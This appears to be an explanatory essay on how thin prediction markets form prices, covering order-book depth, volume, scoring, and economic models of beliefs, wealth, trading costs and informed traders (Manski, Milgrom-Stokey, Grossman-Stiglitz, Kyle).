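# Whether thin prediction markets reveal a real market view: trading volume, the mix of traders and insiders

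## What a prediction market price is and what makes a market thin

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The most common kind, the binary contract, pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People trade these contracts on elections, football matches, the weather, interest rates and the words a politician will use in a speech. Once the outcome is known, the exchange settles the contract by ruling on the result and paying whoever holds the winning side.

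Because the payout is either $1 or nothing, the price can be read as a probability. Suppose a YES contract costs 40 cents. A buyer who gives the event a 50% chance expects to get back 50 cents, a gain of 10 cents. A buyer who gives it a 30% chance expects to lose 10 cents. In general, a buyer who puts the probability at q and pays p expects to make q − p, which is zero when the two are equal. A NO contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. One YES and one NO together always pay $1, so buying NO at 60 cents is the same bet as selling YES at 40 cents.

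Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) says a 40-cent contract "is meant to represent" a 40% chance. The cautious wording is fair, because converting the price directly into a probability ignores fees, the interest traders forgo while the exchange holds their money, and most people's dislike of risk. The conversion also gives only the probability at which a buyer breaks even, which is not necessarily the probability any particular group of people believes. Commentators who quote the price as what "the market" thinks usually treat the two as the same.

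Six exchanges often appear in research on these prices. Three University of Iowa professors started the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1988 to test markets against polls. According to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, their research found that the prices beat the polls three-quarters of the time between 1988 and 2004. TradeSports, an Irish exchange of the 2000s, dealt mostly in sport, while its sister site Intrade covered politics and current affairs until it closed in 2013. PredictIt, which Victoria University of Wellington launched in 2014 as a research project, for years capped each trader's stake in a contract at $850. Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket, founded in 2020, runs on cryptocurrency and has a large international platform outside the CFTC's oversight and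 a newer American one under it.

### The order book

Kalshi and Polymarket each keep an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that traders have posted and not yet withdrawn. Neither platform sets a price itself. The two invented order books below are for the same contract, on whether a city council will approve a new stadium by the end of June.

| | Thin book | Deep book |
|---|---|---|
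| Offers to sell YES | 300 at 58¢ | 60,000 at 45¢ |
| | 200 at 52¢ | 50,000 at 44¢ |
| | 150 at 47¢ | 40,000 at 43¢ |
| Best ask | 100 at 44¢ | 30,000 at 42¢ |
| Best bid | 120 at 38¢ | 25,000 at 40¢ |
| Offers to buy YES | 200 at 35¢ | 35,000 at 39¢ |
| | 400 at 30¢ | 45,000 at 38¢ |

In the thin book, the lowest price at which anyone will sell YES is 44 cents (the best ask), and the highest anyone will pay is 38 cents (the best bid). The spread is the gap between them, 6 cents, and the midpoint is 41 cents. If the last trade took place three days ago at 36 cents, "the price" could mean any of several numbers, and a website may display the midpoint or the last trade without drawing attention to the difference.

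The person who posted 100 contracts at 44 cents is a market maker, which here means anyone who posts a price and waits for someone to accept it. Selling YES at 44 cents is the same as buying NO at 56, so the maker sets aside 56 cents per contract. The taker, who accepts the offer, adds 44 cents to complete the dollar that the winner will receive. The taker trades immediately but pays 3 cents more than the midpoint. Makers need not be firms. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) cites Kalshi's own estimate that big institutional market makers account for only about 5% of matches, while more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals, account for the rest.

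A taker now wants to buy 500 YES contracts immediately. In the thin book, the order fills 100 at 44 cents, 150 at 47, 200 at 52 and the last 50 at 58, for a total of $247.50, or an average of 49.5 cents each. Afterwards the best ask is 58 cents, the midpoint has risen from 41 to 48, and the last trade price has risen from 36 to 58. Anyone who reads the last trade price as a probability will report that the stadium's chances have risen by 22 percentage points, even if no one has learned anything new about the stadium.

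In the deep book, the same order costs $210. It takes 500 of the 30,000 contracts offered at 42 cents, and the best bid, best ask and midpoint do not change.

If other traders are watching and still think the chance is about 41%, some of them will offer to sell at 55 cents, then 50, and the price will drift back. An order book is therefore deeper in practice than it looks when many traders are watching without posting offers. In a neglected market, the price may stay at 58 cents for days.

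### Volume is not depth

Volume, the figure that platforms advertise, is the number or value of contracts traded over a period. Open interest is the number of contracts still outstanding. They can move in opposite directions. If Ana buys 500 YES contracts from Ben, who then holds 500 NO contracts, volume and open interest are both 500. If Ana sells her contracts to Carla, volume rises to 1,000 and open interest stays at 500. If Carla later sells them to Ben, volume rises to 1,500 but open interest falls to zero, because his YES and NO contracts cancel out.

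In July 2026, trading hit records during the football World Cup, but open interest across three platforms fell from about $2 billion to $1.2 billion that month as positions closed after the final, according to *Prediction markets surge as Kalshi Polymarket set records* (2026).

Neither number shows how large an order must be to move the price. That depends on depth, which is how much a trader can buy or sell before the price moves by a stated amount. A buyer willing to pay up to 3 cents above the best ask can get 250 contracts in the thin stadium book and 180,000 in the deep one. Price impact measures the same property in reverse, by how far an order of a given size moves the price. The spread is less informative because it covers only the cost of a very small trade. A book with only 10 contracts offered at 42 cents and 10 bid for at 40 has the same 2-cent spread as the deep book but almost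 no depth.

A thin market is one in which a small order moves the price noticeably, whatever its total volume has been. Suppose traders exchange 3 million contracts during a leadership crisis in a market on who will lead a political party a year from now. The crisis passes, market makers cancel their orders, and today the order book holds bids for 60 contracts at 12 cents and offers of 40 at 21 cents. The page still displays $3 million of genuine volume, but an order for $8.40 buys every contract on offer. Conversely, a market that opened this morning may have no trades but 50,000 contracts waiting on each side. "Small" and "noticeably" need numbers in each case, and researchers can get them more easily from Kalshi, which publishes its quotes, than from Polymarket, whose public records, Bartlett and O'Hara note, contain only completed trades.

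The number of traders is a separate measure from volume. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, found in *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) that ten wallets (accounts on the blockchain) made up 17% of Polymarket's volume on the 2026 congressional races. One person can own several wallets, so fewer than ten people may have been behind those trades. Some traders also inflate volume by trading with themselves.

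### How much people trade, and on what

Trading totals for late 2026 depend heavily on the method of counting. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), citing a count by the venture firm a16z crypto, reports that traders exchanged a record $123.6 billion of contracts in October. That figure is notional, meaning it counts each contract at the $1 it might pay. Pew Research Center uses the same convention. Traders actually paid $22.7 billion, or about 18 cents per contract. A 2-cent long shot adds a full dollar to notional volume, so more trading in long shots raises the headline figure while adding little money. Open interest stood at $3.1 billion.

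Most of this trading has nothing to do with the questions people usually consult prediction markets about. Sports contracts and parlays (also called combos, bets that pay only if several things all happen) made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to November 20, while financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1% (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, Fortune). Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, put Kalshi's third-quarter volume at roughly $142 billion, including about $68 billion in parlays.

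Elections make up a small share of prediction market trading. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde 2026, for Pew) found $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections up to November 4, about 2% of the trading on all prediction markets in October alone. The 2024 elections had drawn $8.5 billion, nearly all of it on the presidency. The 2028 elections had already drawn $3.1 billion, of which all governor's races combined accounted for $51,314.

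Trading volume is also uneven within a single kind of question. ACDC counted 470 congressional races and found 95% of Kalshi's volume in 50 of them; on Polymarket, the top 50 accounted for 75%. Bartlett and O'Hara count roughly a million standalone markets that Kalshi has listed, plus several million parlays that its software generates. A platform's total volume is therefore poor evidence about any one of its prices. Low volume doesn't prove that a market is thin, but it means few people have tested the price by trading against it.

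### Three things "the market view" can mean

When somebody writes that the market gives the stadium a 41% chance, they could mean the traders' average belief, but that average depends on whose beliefs count and how much weight each gets. A trader with $50,000 at stake moves the price more than one with $50, and people who looked at the price and decided not to trade don't move it at all.

Or the writer may mean the best estimate that anyone could form from everything the traders know, which can be far from their average belief. Suppose two traders both start at even odds, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average belief is 70%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. The price matches this estimate only if trading combines the traders' evidence, and it may instead stay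 near the average.

In the most modest sense, a market price is the price that the last few traders accepted. This is always true, but its usefulness depends on how many traders there were, how much they staked, how long ago they traded, and whether the next order would change the price. In the thin stadium market, the last trade was three days old, and $247.50 was enough to replace its price. A price can have this meaning without either of the other two, and this is more likely in thinner markets.

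### Scoring the prices

A single outcome can't show that a 41% forecast was wrong, since events with a 41% chance happen quite often. Researchers therefore judge prices in bulk, and they look for two properties. Calibration is the match between prices and frequencies: of all the events at 30 cents, about 30% should happen. Discrimination is how well the prices separate the events that happen from those that don't. (Forecasting researchers call this resolution, which is confusing, because exchanges use that word for settlement.)

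The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines them. It is the average squared difference between the price, read as a probability, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose ten events, of which five happen, and three sets of prices:

- Every event trades at 50 cents. The calibration is perfect, since half the events happen, but the prices don't separate anything from anything. The score is 0.25.
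- Five events trade at 80 cents, and four of them happen; five trade at 20 cents, and one happens. The calibration is again perfect. In each group four events contribute 0.04 and one contributes 0.64, so the total is 1.60 and the score 0.16.
- The same two groups trade at 95 and 5 cents. The prices separate the events exactly as well as before, but they are too extreme. Each group now contributes 0.9125, and the score worsens to 0.1825.

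A market can be well calibrated and still useless, while a poorly calibrated one can be informative because a reader who knows about the error can correct for it. From a Brier score alone, a reader can't tell whether the problem is poor calibration or uninformative prices. The score also depends on how predictable the events were, so comparing a market on football with a market on coups needs some care.

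In a thin market, the accuracy score also depends heavily on which price the researcher chooses. If the council approves the stadium, the old last trade of 36 cents scores 0.41, the midpoint of 41 cents scores 0.35, and the 58 cents that followed the 500-contract order scores 0.18. That one order makes the market look more than twice as accurate as it did at the old last trade, and it would have made the market look less accurate if the council had voted no.

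## How traders' beliefs turn into a price

Traders who disagree about an event each decide which side to bet on and how much to stake, and the price moves until they want equal numbers of YES and NO contracts. Whether that price equals their average belief depends on how they turn beliefs into stakes and how much money each has.

Researchers who used prediction markets were long vague about how traders' beliefs turn into a price. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, pointed out that the economists who introduced the Iowa Electronic Markets to their colleagues had relied on Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued in 1945 that prices lead to the outcome a single mind would reach if it held all the information scattered among many people. That is a market view in the sense of a best estimate, but Hayek was writing about prices in general and didn't explain how bets on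 a yes-or-no contract would produce one. Manski worked out what such bets would produce, and his result suggests that it is hard to infer traders' beliefs from the price.

### What a price of 70 cents rules out

Manski's traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit and will stake everything they have on any bet they expect to be profitable. They have fixed budgets, which for simplicity can all be equal. They take the price as given because each thinks their own order is too small to move it.

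Let the price be p. Anyone whose belief is above p spends their whole budget on YES and gets 1/p contracts per dollar. Anyone whose belief is below p spends it on NO and gets 1/(1 − p) contracts per dollar. Write s for the share of the money that goes on YES. Every YES contract needs a matching NO, so

s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), and therefore s = p.

At a price of 70 cents, then, traders with 70% of the money think the chance is above 70%, and traders with the other 30% think it is below. We can't infer anything more from the price, because a trader who puts the chance at 71% stakes the same amount as one who is certain.

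At a price of 70 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from about 49% to 91%. It is lowest if the 70% of traders with beliefs above 0.70 are all barely above it and the other 30% are sure the event won't happen, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49. It is highest if the 70% are sure the event will happen and the rest are just under 0.70, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. For any price p, the same reasoning puts the average between p² and 2p − p². The range is widest at 50 cents, from 25% to 75%. At 95 cents, it runs only from about 90% to nearly 100%.

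This result still holds when traders learn from the price, as long as each moves only part of the way from their own belief towards it. Everyone then stays on the same side of the price, so the same price still balances the market. But the traders' beliefs are now closer together, so their average belief is closer to the price.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responded to an early draft by Manski. It argued that supporters had only ever claimed that the price predicts well, and that Manski had offered no way of combining traders' information that predicts better. This is a fair defence of the price as a forecast, but it doesn't justify a journalist's claim that traders believe the chance is 70%.

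### Traders who hold something back

Few people would stake their whole budget on a disagreement of one percentage point. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, and Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, gave the traders logarithmic utility instead. To a person with this attitude to risk, halving their wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. A trader with wealth w and belief q then chooses the number of YES contracts, x, that maximises

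q ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xp).

The first bracket is the trader's wealth if the event happens and the second is their wealth if it doesn't. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where a negative x means buying NO. The stake now grows with the gap between belief and price, so the price depends on how strongly people disagree with it as well as on which side they take. Purchases of YES and NO must match, so the x's of all the traders add up to zero. That happens only when p equals the sum of each trader's wealth times belief, divided by total wealth. In other words, the price is the wealth-weighted average belief, and if wealth has nothing to do with belief, it is the plain average.

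This result, like Manski's, depends on a special assumption. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that, among risk-averse traders who share one attitude to risk, the price always equals the average belief only if that attitude is logarithmic. With other attitudes to risk, the price is usually still close to the average belief. Gjerstad tried five single-peaked distributions of belief, with averages from 30% to 70%, and levels of risk aversion that economists had estimated from real behaviour. The price was always within 0.8 cents of the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and typically found a gap of less than one point. Traders who are less risk-averse than the logarithmic kind tend to pull the price towards 50 cents, while more risk-averse ones push it towards 0 or 100.

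The two sides also differ over which patterns of belief to consider. Manski's limits allow for every possible pattern, including one in which 30% of traders are certain of a result that the rest think unlikely. If traders are risk-neutral, as Manski assumes, but their beliefs are spread evenly between 40% and 100%, the average belief is 70% and the price is 62.5 cents. That gap is large enough to matter but much smaller than the limits allow. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model a worst case, though they concede that prices may mislead when they are close to 0 or 100 cents and beliefs are widely dispersed or something constrains trading.

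Evidence from real markets is hard to get because few people record traders' beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, the TradeSports price for George W. Bush was 55 cents, and about 62% of people in polls thought Bush the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated which distributions of belief could produce both numbers. Under every assumption they tried, the average belief about Bush's chance of winning was between 54% and 59%. They also compared TradeSports prices with the estimates of about 1,300 players per game in a free American football forecasting contest, and found that the two were close. Both comparisons, however, used the beliefs of people other than the traders who set the price.

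### Three traders, one of them rich

Suppose a market has only three traders, all with logarithmic utility. The price is then their wealth-weighted average belief, which is (0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.8 × 1,800) / 2,000 = 0.765.

| Trader | Belief | Wealth | Buys | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 30% | $100 | 259 NO | $61 |
| Emil | 60% | $100 | 92 NO | $22 |
| Farah | 80% | $1,800 | 350 YES | $268 |

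The plain average of the three beliefs is 0.567, almost 20 points below the price of 76.5 cents. Two of the three traders think that price is too high. Dora has staked most of her money on that opinion, while Farah has risked only 15% of hers.

In this example, wealth affects the price far more than attitude to risk does. If all three traders were risk-neutral, the price would be 80 cents. If they were risk-neutral and had $100 each, it would be 60 cents, compared with 56.7 cents under logarithmic utility. Switching between risk neutrality and logarithmic utility changes the price by 3 or 4 cents, while making Farah rich changes it by 20 cents.

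A trader moves the price by their share of all the wealth in the market, multiplied by the gap between their belief and everyone else's average. Without Farah, the price would be 45 cents. She raises it by 31.5 cents when there are two other traders with $100 each. With ten such traders and the same average belief, she would raise it by 22.5 cents, and with a thousand, by about half a cent. In a large crowd, rich optimists and rich pessimists also tend to cancel out. With three traders, that can't be relied on, because the price will be close to whatever the richest one believes.

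Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that an average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth could predict better than an unweighted one if people grow rich by being right. That argument works for money won in similar markets, but not for someone who made a fortune in property and has a hunch about an election, or who wants the price to look high.

All these models also assume that no trader's own order moves the price, which is false in a thin market. Farah would notice that her buying raises the price she pays. If she knew how many contracts Dora and Emil would sell her at each price, and had to buy them all at one price, she would do best to buy 159 contracts at about 63 cents each. The price would then be well below her belief and below the wealth-weighted average. An outsider who sees only the 63-cent price can't tell whether it comes from a cautious rich trader or from several poorer ones who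 agree.

### Eleven traders in a laboratory

Laboratory markets let researchers compare prices with beliefs directly. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin (2026) put 440 people into 40 markets of eleven traders each. In each round, a computer picked one of four urns, which held 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and the contract paid out if most of the marbles in that urn were blue. Each trader privately received a different number within five of the true count. A trader who received 45 could be sure that blue was in the minority, while one who received 50 learned nothing. At least two of the eleven traders knew the outcome for certain in every round.

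If the price had reflected everything the traders together knew, it would have been 0 or 100. If each trader reasoned correctly, their average belief was 29%, 41%, 59% or 71%, depending on the urn. In the 20 markets where people traded for three minutes through an order book, closing prices were statistically indistinguishable from these averages. In the other 20, traders submitted orders without seeing anyone else's, and the computer found a single price that balanced them. These prices stayed closer to 50.

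Theory had suggested the opposite, because traders who can't watch the price can't revise their beliefs, so prices in the sealed markets should have been closer to the average of their original beliefs. Mantovani and Filippin found that people in the sealed markets traded as though they knew less than they did. Attitudes to risk had no detectable effect. The researchers had put cautious and bold traders in separate groups, which in theory should have made prices differ by about 15 cents for the two most lopsided urns. In the order-book markets, the differences were under 4 cents.

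The order-book prices thus came close to the average belief but were not the best estimate. In 22% of those rounds, the price finished on the wrong side of 50. Trading did not teach people the truth either. Participants whose number proved that blue was in the minority put the chance of a blue majority at 4% before trading and 13% afterwards, because they had moved towards the price. Real markets give well-informed people more time and often more money than this experiment did, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a few people who know the answer are enough to make a price right.

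### Why limited money slows the response to news

*Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) showed that when traders have limited money, the price can also move less than news warrants, even if everyone sees the same news and interprets it correctly.

If risk-neutral traders' money is again spread evenly over every belief from 0 to 100%, the price is 50 cents. If news then quadruples the odds of the event, a trader who began at 50% should now believe 80%. But if the price rose to 80 cents, traders who began above 50%, with half of the money, would still buy YES, where each dollar now buys 1.25 contracts. The other half of the money would be on NO, where each dollar buys five. Traders would want four times as many NO contracts as YES, so the price can't stay at 80 cents.

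The market balances at 67 cents, where everyone who began above 33% buys YES. These traders have two-thirds of the money and get 1.5 contracts per dollar, while the remaining third of the money buys three NO contracts per dollar, so the numbers of YES and NO contracts match. Good news raises everyone's belief, but it also changes which trader's belief equals the price, from one who began at 50% to a more sceptical one who began at 33%.

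The effect is smaller when traders start with more similar beliefs. It persists with logarithmic utility, under which the price in this example would be 72 cents. That equals the average belief after the news but is still below 80 cents, so a price can match the average belief and still underreact. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the effect vanishes if people's willingness to take risks doesn't depend on their wealth, or if the exchange limits how many contracts a person may hold instead of how much money they may invest. The Iowa markets limited the money each trader could invest to $500.

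The argument holds only if the amount of money traders have is fixed. If outsiders see a price of 67 cents, think it should be 80 and bring new money, the gap will shrink. A well-known market has many such outsiders, but a thin one may have none. The mechanism that creates the gap also makes likely outcomes too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive, which is one possible source of the favourite-longshot bias.

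### Errors that nobody is paid enough to correct

The discussion so far has assumed that trading is free. In practice, a trader who thinks a price is wrong will trade only if the expected gain exceeds the costs, which leaves a range of prices that nobody has a reason to change.

The spread accounts for part of this range. In the thin stadium market described earlier, traders could sell at 38 cents or buy at 44. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, buying makes sense only to someone who puts the chance above 45%, and selling only to someone who puts it below 37%. Everyone watching could put the chance at 44% while the midpoint stayed at 41 cents. One of them could avoid the spread by posting a bid at 42 cents, but nobody may accept it, and anyone who does may know more. Exchanges sometimes charge for posting offers too. Kalshi began to do so on parlays in August 2026, according to *Polymarket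 Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026).

Position limits stop people who are willing to pay these costs from trading as much as they would like. If no one in the three-trader market could stake more than $100, the price would be 63 cents instead of 76.5. Whether the lower price is better depends on whether Farah is right. A limit matters less when the order book is nearly empty. All the YES contracts on offer in the thin stadium market cost $392.50 in total, so one trader could have bought them all under PredictIt's old cap of $850.

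The remaining cost is the interest traders give up while their money is tied up in a contract, and it is largest for long shots. Suppose a YES contract costs 3 cents and settles in a year, and a trader is certain that the event won't happen. Betting against it means paying 97 cents for a NO contract and collecting $1 a year later, a return of 3.1%. Cash can earn about as much with no risk. Robinhood's *High-Yield Cash Program interest rate (APY)* listed 3.35% for Gold subscribers in February 2026, at which 97 cents earns 3.2 cents in a year. Even a trader who is certain would do better to keep the cash and leave the price at 3 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 1% expects to make only 2 cents from the bet.

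At that interest rate, nobody gains by betting against a worthless one-year contract unless its price exceeds 3.2 cents. The threshold is 0.3 cents for a contract that settles in a month and 6.4 cents for one that settles in two years. This deters only bets against a contract, because someone who thinks a 3-cent contract is too cheap ties up just 3 cents by buying it. Prices of a few cents on distant events are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

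The threshold also depends on who is trading. Interactive Brokers' *Interest Rates*, with figures for November 13, 2026, lists a return of 2.96% on $80,000 of cash in a large account and nothing on $5,000 in a small one. The small saver gives up no interest by betting against the long shot, but would make only about $3 for every $97 bet. Traders with enough money to move the price can earn interest on it instead, so they have less reason to make the bet.

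Exchanges can remove much of this cost by paying interest on staked money. Kalshi pays it on both cash and open positions. The rate began at 4.05%, and Kalshi's help page now lists a variable 3.50%, subject to a minimum balance. At that rate, a 97-cent NO contract earns about 3.4 cents of interest a year on top of the 3 cents from the bet, so the trader no longer has to choose between earning interest and making the bet. Polymarket pays a variable 4.00% a year from its own treasury, but only in markets that it selects. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* lists the first of these as the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms and the leadership of several countries, including Russia and China. Traders in an obscure market that Polymarket hasn't selected still earn no interest on their stakes.

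Traders can also free up their own money by borrowing. Hoffman reported in September 2026 that Kalshi would allow this on some contracts (*Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, 2026). Correcting a price with borrowed money is worthwhile only if the loan costs less than the bet earns, which is hard to achieve when a 97-cent bet earns 3 cents.

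## Why informed traders need uninformed ones to trade against

A trader who knows that a price is wrong by more than the cost of trading still needs someone to take the other side. Traders in Manski's and Gjerstad's models always find someone, because nobody in those models asks why another person is willing to bet. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that when everyone does ask, private information alone gives no one a reason to trade.

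### A bet that both sides should refuse

Their example, an even-money bet between two people, also fits the stadium contract. Gita is thinking of buying YES at 50 cents, and Hugo is thinking of taking the other side. The evidence about the council's vote is in one of five states. Both know all the figures below, but each can only partly tell which state is true.

| State | Chance of this state | Chance of YES in this state | Gita knows it is | Hugo knows it is |
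|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true state is 3. Gita knows that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks YES is two-thirds likely. Hugo knows that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks NO is two-thirds likely. Each expects to win, so they bet.

But each could learn something from the other's willingness to bet. In state 1, Hugo would know that YES had an 80% chance and would refuse. So if Gita knows that the state is 1 or 2 and Hugo accepts, it must be 2, where she has only a 25% chance of winning. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". She would also refuse in state 5, so Hugo should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". In state 3, Gita knows that Hugo would refuse if the state were 4, so his acceptance means that it is 3 and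 her chance is 50%. The bet no longer favours her, and she will turn it down if she dislikes risk at all.

The general theorem has four premises:

- Traders dislike risk, or at least don't seek it.
- Before the private information arrives, they have already made every exchange that would benefit both sides. (Economists call this position Pareto-optimal.) Nobody still needs insurance or cash, so the only reason left to trade is the hope of winning.
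- They agree on what evidence means. They may disagree about the stadium's chances, but they agree on how likely a particular leak would be if the council were going to approve, and how likely if it weren't.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that both sides want to: each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Under these premises, people who dislike risk won't trade at all. If the evidence made some trade beneficial to everyone, they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever such evidence appeared. That agreement would itself have been a beneficial exchange, which contradicts the premise that none remained at the start. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him.

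The theorem does allow people to bet on opinions they held from the start. Someone who gives the stadium a 30% chance and someone who gives it 80% can bet against each other once, but new private evidence then gives neither a reason to bet again.

### Why people trade anyway

People who bet for fun violate the premise that no beneficial exchange remains. Someone who enjoys a match more with $20 on it gains from the bet even while expecting to lose a little. Hedgers also violate it. A builder who will lose a contract if the council votes no can buy NO as insurance, and may be willing to pay more than its expected payout.

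Overconfident traders violate the premise about evidence, because they treat a hunch as stronger evidence than anyone else would. Other traders never consider what the other side's willingness to bet implies, so the common knowledge is missing. Even a little carelessness is enough, since Milgrom and Stokey show that Gita and Hugo still bet if each checks whether the other would accept but assumes that the other isn't doing the same.

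Black (1986), in *Noise*, thought that people trade on worthless information because they like trading or because they can't tell it from real information. Dow and Gorton (1994), in *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, argued that some fund managers may also trade to look busy, because clients can't tell a manager who has rightly decided not to trade from one who is doing nothing.

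All these motives are equally useful to an informed trader. If Hugo might be betting for fun, his accepting the bet no longer proves that he has evidence that Gita is wrong, so she can bet on what she knows.

Some questions attract fewer uninformed traders than others. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"* (Gelman, 2024) quotes an argument by Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish that prediction markets lack both savers, who can earn more elsewhere, and gamblers, who want quick results. That leaves only skilled traders, with no weaker ones to profit from. In late March 2024, people had bet £227,421 on a minor tennis match then in progress, but only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer. Gamblers have since arrived in large numbers, but mostly to bet on sport and parlays, so the argument now applies mainly to slow or obscure questions.

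### Prices that move without trades

Milgrom and Stokey also proved that, once traders have received their evidence, there is always a set of prices that reveals everything they collectively know, even though nobody trades at those prices. In theory, then, a market with no volume could have a perfect price. Milgrom and Stokey did not explain how the information would get into the price. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that their approach avoids this problem by assuming that every trader can already calculate the right price.

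On a real order book, public news can move the price without a trade, because market makers cancel their offers and post new ones. The price in an idle market may therefore reflect all public news. It is less likely to reflect private information, because a trader who posts a higher bid based on such information reveals part of it and earns nothing unless someone accepts the bid.

### Why a perfect price would leave nobody to pay for research

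Gathering information usually takes time or money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that a price therefore cannot reflect all of it. If it did, any researcher could stop doing research, read the price and do just as well. Everyone would reason this way, so nobody would do research and the price would contain no information. But a single person who did the research could then profit from it, so that situation could not last either.

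In their model, a price can settle down only if something besides information moves it. Some traders pay a cost, c, to learn part of what determines an asset's payoff, while the rest watch the price. Random changes in supply also move the price, so the watchers can't tell whether a rise comes from good news or from scarcity. (In a prediction market, uninformed orders have the same effect.) More traders take up research until the gain from it only just covers the cost. At that point, the share of the researchers' knowledge that is missing from the price is

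(e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where a measures the traders' dislike of risk and n is the variance that research can explain divided by the variance that it can't. If 2ac is 0.1 and n is 1, the price misses about 11% of what the researchers know. Doubling the cost of research raises that to 22%.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes research more profitable, so more people do it, and in this model their trades exactly offset the extra noise.

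Grossman and Stiglitz also found that trading dries up when there is very little noise, when research is so cheap that everyone does it, or when it is so expensive that nobody does. So low volume can accompany a price that reflects nearly all the available information or one that reflects none. A contract may go untraded because it covers a vote whose result has already leaked to everyone, or a regulator's decision that no one has studied.

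### Kyle's model of the informed trader's profit

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) presents a model that can be used to calculate exactly how much uninformed trading it takes to make research worthwhile. The simplest version has one round of trading. A single informed trader knows the contract's value, v. Everyone else knows only that v has an average of p₀ and a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of σv. Kyle calls the informed trader an insider, but the mathematics is the same for someone who learned v through research.

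The informed trader orders x contracts. Uninformed traders together order a random number, u, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σu. Negative numbers mean sales. Market makers see the total, x + u, but not its two parts. They set the price at the contract's expected value given that total, so they break even on average.

Suppose they raise the price by λ for each contract in the total order. An informed trader who buys x contracts then expects a profit of

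(v − p₀ − λx)x,

which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. That is half the number that would push the price all the way to v. The informed trader holds back because each extra contract raises the price of all the others. The market makers know this and choose the λ that best predicts v from the total order. Only one positive value fits both sides' behaviour:

λ = ½ × σv/σu.

Price impact is ½ × σv / σu, where σv is the standard deviation of the value v and σu is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. The informed trader's expected profit is ½ × σv × σu. After trading, half of the initial variance in v remains.

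For a binary contract, v is best read as the probability the research supports. Suppose v averages 50 cents and σv is 20 cents. The table compares a quiet market with a busy one.

| | Quiet market | Busy market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of uninformed orders | 1,000 contracts | 100,000 contracts |
| Price impact of a 1,000-contract order | 10¢ | 0.1¢ |
| Informed trader's expected profit | $100 | $10,000 |
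| Typical price error if the information is free | 14¢ | 14¢ |
| Typical price error if it costs $500 | 20¢ | 14¢ |

If the informed trader finds that the contract is worth 70 cents, the best order in the quiet market is to buy 1,000 contracts. If the uninformed orders cancel out, the price rises to 60 cents and the expected profit is $100. If uninformed traders sell 1,000 contracts, the total order is zero, the price stays at 50 cents and the profit is $200. If they buy 1,000, the price rises to 70 cents and there is no profit. In the busy market, the best order is to buy 100,000 contracts. If the uninformed orders cancel out there, the price is again 60 cents, but the profit is $10,000.

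The busy market is a hundred times deeper, but if the information is free, the informed trader trades a hundred times as much and the price is no more accurate. In Kyle's formula, depth also increases when there is less private information, and halving σv doubles it. A market may therefore be deep only because traders are unlikely to have private information.

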